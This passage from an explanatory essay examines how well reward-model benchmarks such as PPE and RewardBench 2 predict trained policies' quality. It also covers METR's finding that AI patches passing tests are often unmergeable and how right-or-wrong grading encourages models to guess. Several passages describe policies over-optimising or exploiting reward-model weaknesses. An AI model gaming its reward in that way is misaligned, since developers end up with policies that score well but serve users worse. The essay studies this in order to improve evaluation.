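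Here p is a response's probability under the current policy, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and τ plays the same role as in the KL penalty. The training algorithm puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose the chosen response has become twice as probable as at the start, and the rejected one half as probable. With τ at 0.1, the value in this experiment, the gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The formula then gives the recorded choice a probability of only 53 per cent, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to widen the gap.

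The reward models were used only to label the pairs. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. Each reward model scored all 16 responses to a prompt. The response it scored highest became the chosen response, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same draw for every reward model.

Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes. The Bradley-Terry model turned these votes into Arena scores, which use the same scale as chess ratings.

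| Reward model | Mean correctness | MATH | Agreement with human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 0.73 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 62.4% | 1176 |
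| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.70 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 0.65 | 59.3% | 1172 |

The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so voters would choose the best over the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy, and the votes are too close to rank those four.

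A reward model's size did not predict how good a policy it would produce. Nemotron, the largest reward model by far, came last. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version, even though the larger version had higher mean correctness.

### Which scores went with better policies?

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no such relation. The published scores give these correlations with the Arena scores of the trained policies:

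| Measure in PPE | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| MATH | 0.75 |
| Agreement with human votes | 0.71 |
| Mean correctness | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.49 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.41 |
| IFEval | 0.16 |
| GPQA | 0.15 |

Frick and colleagues also found that MATH predicted best among the five checkable benchmarks. They concluded that agreement with human votes predicted better than correctness overall, because correctness and human preference don't always coincide. That holds for the average of the five benchmarks, but on these figures MATH alone did at least as well as the votes.

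Agreement with votes also had an advantage as a predictor, because the pairs used to measure it, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Its success is therefore less interesting than the fact that MATH predicted the final votes about as well.

The correlation may still be due to chance. With nine reward models, two unrelated measures will show a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The researchers compared 25 combinations of benchmark and metric on the correctness half of PPE and 49 on the other half, so chance has probably inflated the best results. Their highest correlation, 0.80, came from judging reward models mainly by their weakest categories of Arena prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, but a policy that learns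 from a fixed set of pairs has little opportunity to do so.

Arena can also adjust its scores for style by estimating how much length and formatting affect the votes and removing that effect. Frick and colleagues report that correlations with the adjusted scores were slightly lower for the vote-based measures and unchanged for the correctness measures. They suggest that correctness may be the more robust guide to quality apart from style. The published scores support this only weakly. After the adjustment, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.66 for agreement with votes, from 0.75 to 0.72 for MATH and from 0.60 to 0.58 for mean correctness. With only nine reward models, differences of a few hundredths are too small to support a conclusion.

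Some measures that look sensible did not predict which reward models would train good policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models in PPE's vote data almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it trained one of the worst policies. Across the nine reward models, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with the Arena scores, and RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with them. The researchers picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which makes a positive correlation harder to find, but anyone choosing among the top entries on that leaderboard would have had the same problem.

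### What happens without the best and the worst

The correlation between mean correctness and Arena score is 0.60, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one. Much of the correlation comes from two reward models. Athene-RM-70B has by far the highest mean correctness and trained the best policy, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has by far the lowest and trained one of the worst.

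| Correlation | All nine reward models | Without those two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness and Arena score | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| MATH and Arena score | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with votes and Arena score | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Mean correctness and agreement with votes | 0.73 | −0.28 |

The last row gives the most direct evidence on whether reward models that recognise correct answers also choose what people choose. They do across all nine models, but there is no sign of this among the seven in the middle.

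Correctness may still be a useful predictor. Removing the extremes from almost any dataset weakens its correlations. The seven remaining reward models have mean correctness scores between 0.60 and 0.64, and rounding the published figures to two decimals obscures differences this small. With only seven points, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8.

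But developers usually have to choose within a range like this, and the experiment doesn't help them decide between reward models that score 0.61 and 0.63. Hardly anyone needs a correlation study to prefer a model at 0.69 to one at 0.56.

### Other tests of open-ended judgement

Researchers can also look for a relation outside Chatbot Arena. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a new reward model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and compares it with nine public models on several benchmarks. One of these, RMB, takes real users' requests to chatbots and uses an LLM judge to label the better response.

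| Model | PPE correctness | PPE human votes | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 60.8 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.8 | 66.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.2 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
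| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |

The models' scores on PPE's correctness half have a rank correlation of about −0.2 with their scores on RMB, and about the same with their scores on human votes. GPT-4o, for example, is second from the bottom on correctness but at the top on RMB and human votes.

These negative numbers are fragile because five of the nine models are LLM judges, whose scores depend on how the researcher words the request. In PPE's own results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the correct response in 59 per cent of pairs with one judging prompt and 68 per cent with another, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does so in 59 and 63 per cent. The table has the lower figure for both models. With the higher figures, the correlation between correctness and RMB changes from −0.2 to +0.2, so it is best treated as no evidence either way.

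Liu and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison between a scalar reward model and a generative one. They built both on Gemma-2-27B and kept the training data and settings as similar as the two designs allowed. The scalar model scored higher on PPE's correctness half, with 66.7 per cent against 59.8, but lower on RMB, with 57.9 per cent against 69.0.

The scalar model also agreed with more of PPE's human votes than the generative model did, 68.3 per cent against 64.7, so the two tests of open-ended judgement rank the models in opposite orders. RMB may favour the generative model because its labels came from an LLM judge, and a generative reward model may judge more like one. Whether a checkable score predicts "human preferences" therefore depends partly on whose preferences the other benchmark contains.

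RewardBench 2 has a similar reversal between two of its subsets. On Math, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scores 89.8 per cent, while the small scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 77.6. On Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, Gemini scores 80.5 per cent and the Skywork model 98.4. Focus uses general requests, including writing tasks, but it is hardly a test of taste, since a response to the wrong question is plainly worse.

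Malik and colleagues trained reward models of their own that help explain how this can happen. They started from the same language models and changed only the preference data. One dataset came from Tulu, a family of open language models, and the other from the makers of the Skywork reward models. For each combination they report the best model they obtained:

| Starting model | Preference data | Math | Factuality | Focus |
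|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 62.3 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 60.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 63.9 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 66.7 | 62.5 | 92.3 |

Switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised the Focus score by 16 to 22 points and lowered the Factuality score by 11 to 13, but changed the Math score by less than three points. The starting model mattered far more than the data for math. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at math, outscored even those built on 70-billion-parameter models.

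This fits the distinction between competence and valuation. A reward model seems to inherit much of its mathematical competence from the language model it is built on, and to learn from the preference data which other qualities to reward. A developer could change those other qualities almost completely without any sign of it in the mathematics score.

### Good scores help best-of-N more than reinforcement learning

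Malik and colleagues then tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts the results of using a reward model, starting with best-of-N. A small Tulu model trained only on example responses wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average benchmark scores of the responses they selected.

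This is by far the largest sample in the literature on the question, and the correlation is high. But it compares scores on right-or-wrong tasks almost entirely with scores on other right-or-wrong tasks. Only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, uses open-ended requests and an LLM judge. The others cover mathematics, code, facts, reasoning puzzles and instructions that a program can check.

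Among the subsets, Factuality had the highest correlation with the results. Math was especially predictive of results on the mathematics and code benchmarks. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, which the researchers attribute to the lack of benchmarks requiring those skills, not to the skills being less valuable in a reward model. If more of the benchmarks had been open-ended, Focus might have had a higher correlation and Math a lower one.

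The choice of policy also helped. The researchers tried stronger policies and found them unsuitable, because most of the policies' 16 responses were already correct and the reward model's choice among them made little difference. The score will probably matter less to a developer with a strong policy.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and averaged each trained model's results on nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

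| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Correctness half of PPE | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on data that included Tulu's | 49.8–68.5 | 57.5–61.6 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.8–67.1 | 59.3–59.5 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 63.7–64.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
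| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 40.0–54.5 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first row, the scores on RewardBench 2 differ by almost 19 points, but the results after PPO differ by only 1.2. Among decent reward models from the right family, a higher score made no visible difference to the results of training. The benchmark identified the terrible reward models in the last row, but nobody would train a policy with those except as an experiment.

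The three reward models built on Llama had the highest scores on both benchmarks and the best results with best-of-16. In PPO they were the worst apart from the sabotaged ones, and one of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. They did worse in PPO because the policy came from the Tulu family and they did not, although both families descend from the same Llama base model. PPO results were also somewhat worse when the prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data (second row).

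It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. Reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own family, but this small bias doesn't obviously explain a loss of four or five points. The researchers repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They recommend copying the method that produced a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

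Mixing these groups produces strange correlations. Without the three sabotaged reward models, scores on PPE's correctness half correlate at 0.85 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results. The second correlation is negative because the three Llama-based models happen to be both the most accurate and the worst matched to the policy, not because recognising correct answers harms training.

Across the same 14 reward models, scores on the correctness half of PPE and the human-vote half have a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.93 when the sabotaged models are included. The interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.15 to 0.87, so this is better evidence of a positive relation than the seven middling models in PPE's own experiment. But one team trained all 14, largely on the same two datasets, and they are more alike than reward models from different developers would be.

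### Same accuracy, different policies

In practice nobody has the true standard, so it is hard to say how much of this disappointing record is due to accuracy as a measure. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this problem as Gao and colleagues had, by treating a reward model as the true standard. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and each of the other nine as an imperfect substitute for it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs, and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when optimised against the substitute.

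Higher agreement was associated with better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But substitutes with nearly the same accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

They also split the prompts by subject, so their results show whether accuracy in one subject predicts performance in another:

| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with results on chat prompts, best-of-N | Correlation with results on chat prompts, PPO |
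|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Harder chat | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on mathematics predicted best-of-N results on chat about as well as accuracy on chat did. It predicted very little about PPO results, even on mathematics, where the correlation was 0.15.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about answer keys. First, "accuracy on mathematics" means agreement with the gold reward model about mathematical responses, whether or not those responses are correct. Second, the ten reward models differ only in how many labels the researchers reversed, so a model that is worse at one subject is probably worse at all of them. That should make it easier to predict one subject from another than it is with real reward models, which come from different data and different base models and can be good at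 mathematics and bad at chat. If mathematics predicts chat poorly under PPO even in this favourable setting, there is little reason to expect it to predict better elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would tell a developer if a reward model's errors were simple, meaning independent of true quality and, like it, normally distributed. Pairwise accuracy A then determines what share of an apparent improvement is real. The researchers solved the relation numerically, but it reduces to

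real share = sin²( π × (A − ½) )

The real share is 10 per cent at an accuracy of 0.6, 35 per cent at 0.7 and 90 per cent at 0.9. In this idealised world, accuracy would be the only measure needed, and even small gains would be worth having.

The measured results didn't always follow this curve. With some gold models, true quality levelled off as optimisation increased, roughly as simple errors would predict, but with others it fell for nearly every substitute. Quality falls only if errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses, and accuracy averaged over ordinary pairs reveals little about those responses. PPO pushes a policy further towards them than best-of-N does, which may be why accuracy predicts PPO's results less well.

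Changing the design of the test can improve its predictions somewhat. When Wen and colleagues compared five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation with the results of PPO rose from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most ways of scoring the comparison. The most informative pairs for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one, while those for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one. A benchmark that pairs right answers with obvious blunders may therefore test the wrong part of the quality range for reinforcement learning.

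In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues, the team behind RewardMATH, looked for the benchmark designs that best predict how badly a policy will over-optimise. The designs that did well kept correct and incorrect responses similar in everything except correctness, made several comparisons per prompt and drew responses from a variety of models. But designs that correlated extremely highly with over-optimisation were worse at predicting some other results of training. The paper advises treating over-optimisation as a useful tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

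### When the policy's own task is checkable

A score predicts the result of training much better when the policy will face the same kind of task as the test. Wang, Guo and colleagues used models they had tested on PRIME, their benchmark that includes correct answers with flawed derivations, to supply rewards in training. In two comparisons, accuracy on PRIME explained 94 and 92 per cent of the variation (R²) in the trained policies' results. The equivalent figure in PPE's experiment, where the correlation was 0.60, is 36 per cent. So a developer who wants a policy that solves mathematics and engineering problems has good reason to choose the grader that scores best on such problems.

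The relation is weaker even for tasks that differ only modestly from those with answer keys. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions that have no answer key. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each question, and a language model decides which ones a response meets. The paper compared 12 such graders, chosen from 52 candidates, by how closely their verdicts matched those of three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). The same three models graded the trained Qwen3 models on other questions.

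Agreement helped identify very weak graders. On the hard medical questions, LFM2 24B had an agreement score of 0.54 (measured by F1, where 1 is perfect) and trained poor policies, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.83 and trained one of the best. But Gemma 4 26B trained an equally good policy with a score of only 0.76, and Qwen3 8B, with about the same score, trained one that ended up worse than it was before training.

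On the wider set of medical questions, a policy trained with Grok 4.20 as the grader scored 0.46 and one trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the three leading models. Across all the subjects, always using the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B led to scores an average of one point lower than using the best grader tried in each case. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a grader in advance might do worse.

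Plesner and colleagues give one reason why agreement doesn't fully predict the result of training. Their training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the others. A grader that is too strict with every response by the same amount therefore gets many criteria wrong but still trains the policy correctly. A grader that makes fewer mistakes can train it worse if those mistakes favour one style of answer, because the policy is then rewarded for that style.

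## What does a right-or-wrong label leave out when the answer can be checked?

A right-or-wrong label leaves out differences among correct responses and among incorrect ones. PPE and similar benchmarks use only pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so a reward model's benchmark score doesn't depend on whether it prefers a clear correct proof to a muddled correct one, or a nearly correct answer to nonsense.

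Such pairs are common. PPE has 32 responses to each prompt, which makes 496 possible pairs:

| Correct responses out of 32 | One correct, one incorrect | Both correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 6 | 378 |
| 16 | 256 | 120 | 120 |
| 28 | 112 | 378 | 6 |

With 28 correct responses, about three quarters of the pairs contain two correct ones, and the test can't use those pairs. Suppose two reward models always score correct responses above incorrect ones, but among correct responses, one prefers the clearest and the other the most condescending. Both would get 100 per cent on the test, although a developer who trained a strong policy with the second would soon notice the policy's condescension.

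A right-or-wrong label also doesn't measure whether a response's length and level suit the reader. If a parent asks why the sky is blue so they can tell a six-year-old, one response might explain that air scatters blue light more than red, while another might derive how scattering depends on the fourth power of the wavelength. Both are correct, but only the first is much use to the parent. Among incorrect responses, a program that fails one test in a hundred gets the same label as a program that doesn't run.

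### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a reviewer's judgement on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it hadn't seen, 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) and found none that a project could merge unchanged.

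| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four patches are far too few to estimate rates precisely. But apart from the first row, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so the same patches might have been good enough elsewhere.

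A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used project maintainers, who decide which patches to merge. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

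Some of these rejections were for bugs or for breaking other code. Better tests could have caught those problems, so these cases are label errors caused by thin test suites. Other rejections were only for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The "correct" label was accurate for those patches, but it wasn't enough to decide whether they were acceptable.

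The tests also missed differences in code quality between models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of patches that passed the tests and went to the maintainers (60, 61 and 63). But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality, and described the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and newer models may do better. Maintainers are also noisy judges, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that had already been merged. A benchmark that used their verdicts as gold labels would measure more of what matters, but its labels would be less reliable.

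### Which mix of qualities do programmers vote for?

In *SWE-IF*, first released as Vibe Checker, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked how well tests explain programmers' preferences. They wrote 30 instructions on matters such as line length, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks whether code follows it. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A recursive program returns the right numbers and passes the tests, but it isn't what the user asked for.

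The researchers added these instructions to 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems and ran 31 language models on them. They then combined each model's test score with its score for following instructions:

combined score = α × (instruction following) + (1 − α) × (tests passed)

They compared the result with the models' ratings from more than 800,000 votes on coding prompts in Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. For the practical tasks, the Pearson correlation was highest with 40 per cent of the weight on instruction following, and the rank correlation was highest with 70 per cent. The best mixes for contest problems were similar.

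A mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone, because the researchers could have set α to 0 or 1. They report a clear improvement, but they chose the weights using the same ratings they were trying to match. The difference between 40 and 70 per cent is another reason not to treat the weights as a measure of how much programmers care about each quality. The voters also hadn't given these instructions, so a model's instruction score may partly reflect general carefulness.

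On practical tasks, instruction following alone predicted the votes better than tests alone, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher, but tests alone did better on contest problems. Zhong and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions as they work. Its rankings correlated weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks.

### Reward-model benchmarks that go beyond tests

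Some benchmarks now test reward models on more than correctness. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on one of these, Themis-CodeRewardBench, and found that the models had limited skill at judging anything except correctness. They then trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five of the benchmark's criteria. Learning the other four criteria didn't necessarily make a model worse at judging correctness, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from the training data.

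An earlier benchmark, in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), has 660 pairs of correct and wrong programs, 207 pairs of secure and vulnerable ones, and further pairs that differ in speed. It also has 145 pairs on which three annotators gave no conflicting preferences. The benchmark removes comments from the code when testing correctness, speed or security, because they shouldn't affect the verdict. This prevents a confident comment from misleading a reward model, but comments also help people understand the program.

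Adding labels doesn't settle how to combine them. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists speed, simplicity and conciseness as qualities people want when programs do the same thing, but classes them as having no objectively verifiable best solution. A computer can time two programs or count the paths through them, but those measurements don't determine whether a small gain in speed is worth code that is harder to read.

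Other qualities matter only in combination with correctness. A program that does nothing may be perfectly secure, so several benchmarks covered in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) run both functional and security tests on the same code. The review also lists SWE-CI, which measures correctness over a project's history of changes. This is closer to what maintainers want than a single round of tests, because code that works now may be hard to change later.

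### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

For factual questions, a binary label also leaves out whether the answer was a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing partly because nearly all popular evaluations reward guessing.

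Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty. A policy that has probability p of being right can expect

score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × penalty

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a guess with probability p of being correct scores p on average. Not answering scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, however unsure the policy is.

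| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Guess with an 80% chance of being right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at t/(1 − t). A penalty of 3 corresponds to t = 0.75. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this level, but its own formula gives 3.)

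The same problem affects preference pairs. Suppose a user needs someone's date of birth for an official form, and a wrong date would do three times as much harm as the right one would do good. If the policy has a 30 per cent chance of guessing correctly, the user would want it to answer "I don't know". But when a pair contains a lucky guess and an "I don't know", the checker labels the guess as better, which is the wrong gold label given the policy's chance of being right.

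Suppose the policy answers a question about a date 32 times, with 7 correct guesses, 17 wrong guesses and 8 responses of "I don't know". A checker that accepts only the right date marks the last 25 wrong. This produces 56 pairs in which a lucky guess is labeled better than "I don't know". The test leaves out the 136 pairs of a wrong guess and "I don't know" because both responses have the same label, even though "I don't know" is clearly better. A reward model that can't identify the right date and sensibly scores "I don't know" above any guess gets all 56 pairs wrong and gets no credit for the other 136.

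A user is better off with the right date than with no date, so a reward model that can identify the right date should rank a correct guess first, as the label implies. But it should also rank "I don't know" above a wrong date, and by a wide enough margin. Suppose 30 per cent of the policy's guesses are right. If a reward model gives 1 to a right date, 0 to "I don't know" and −3 to a wrong date, guesses average −1.8 during training and the policy learns to say "I don't know". If it gives 1, 0 and 0, the policy learns to guess, even though both reward models get 100 per cent on the pairs in the test.

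Pairs like these are probably rare in PPE, because its prompts ask for an answer and most responses attempt one. But four of its five source benchmarks are among the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, and none of the four gives credit for "I don't know". Human votes may not correct for this, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered a response's rating more than factual errors did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, like benchmarks, encourage guessing.

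Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, which sets how confident the policy should be before it answers. A reward-model benchmark could do the same and add pairs that compare a wrong answer with an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") would be crude. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been a true and somewhat informative answer, but a checker that requires a day and a month would mark it wrong.

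### A proof can be correct and explain little

Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs both for the certainty they give and for "imparting understanding". For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². One proof uses induction. If the sum so far is n², adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². Another proof arranges n² dots in a square and adds a strip of 2n + 1 dots along two sides, which makes the next larger square. Both proofs are correct, but many readers will see why the pattern holds only from the square.

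In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified. AI systems can now solve major problems, and the signatories fear that producing results ever faster will leave mathematicians no time for this work.

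They are writing about research, not reward models, but a label that records only whether a proof is correct has the same limitation. A policy trained on such labels gets the same reward for a proof that people can learn from as for one that nobody can follow.

Not all mathematicians accept that understanding is the main goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and see understanding as a very important means, to those who want understanding and see problem-solving as the means. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the signatories about the value of understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that ideas of what counts as understanding change, and that a community may need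 to interpret an AI's proof just as it does a long human one. These views differ on goals and on who does the explaining, but understanding matters in all of them, and a right-or-wrong label doesn't measure it.

Failed attempts can be valuable. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which are themselves 6 apart. He found that repeatedly taking gaps in this way produces a constant sequence for any nth powers. A checker would have given his attempt the same mark as a blank page, even though it taught him something that helped him years later.

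### What the Ties subset repairs

RewardBench 2 has one subset, Ties, that compares correct answers with each other. Each of its 102 prompts has several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. Malik and colleagues score a reward model on whether it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones.

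Suppose a reward model scores answers to the request "Name a colour of the rainbow". It gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and the other correct colours something in between. Its highest score for a wrong answer is 3.5, for "brown", so it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But it fails the margin test, because the 0.7 gap between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the arbitrary 0.8 gap between two correct answers, "red" and "green".

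Small preferences like this can have large effects in training. Under a KL penalty with weight τ, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales. With τ at 0.1, a score gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by about 3,000, so a user who asks for a colour will almost always get red. That does little harm here, but the same effect could make a policy give every user the same proof or the same style of program.

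Ties appears to measure something that Math doesn't. Across the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on the two subsets correlate at only about 0.1. The list includes only models with high overall averages, which tends to weaken such correlations. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Math score (89.8) but scores 81.1 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scores 71.6 on Math and 90.6 on Ties.

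Ties only partly fixes this because its correct answers are equally good by design. A reward model that gave 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one would do perfectly on Ties, even though it would give a clear explanation and a confusing one the same score if both were correct. A good reward model should give correct responses different scores when they differ in quality, but Ties can't reward that. It also doesn't test whether the model scores a near miss above nonsense, or "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

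### Does correctness come first?

A defender of right-or-wrong labels can reply that these other qualities matter only once the answer is right. Nobody wants a well-documented program that returns the wrong result, so a test should measure correctness first. This reply is convincing when a wrong answer is worthless and the user needs only the answer. Contest problems are like this, and on them Zhong and colleagues found that tests alone matched programmers' votes better than instruction following alone.

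It is less convincing for everyday software. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's patches ready to merge. The average was 26 minutes for patches that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. A passing patch therefore needed roughly 22 minutes less work than a failing one, but it still wasn't ready to merge. The estimates are rough, and only four patches had passed, but they give no reason to think the remaining problems were minor.

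A developer can't always get the answer right first and improve the rest afterwards. Zhong and colleagues gave models five instructions, either together with the task or one at a time after the model had written a first version. On practical tasks, the share of programs that passed the tests fell by about 6 per cent when the instructions came with the task, and by about 9 per cent when they came afterwards. Tidying up working code sometimes broke it. A reward model that guides such edits has to weigh the improvement against the risk of breaking the code.

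Even when correctness matters most, several responses are often correct, and a right-or-wrong label doesn't distinguish between them. If a policy answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, best-of-16 will have about 15 correct responses to choose from. A reward model with perfect accuracy on checkable pairs would reliably avoid the one wrong response, but we couldn't predict from its test score which of the other 15 it would pick.

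## How do reward models do where there is no answer to check?

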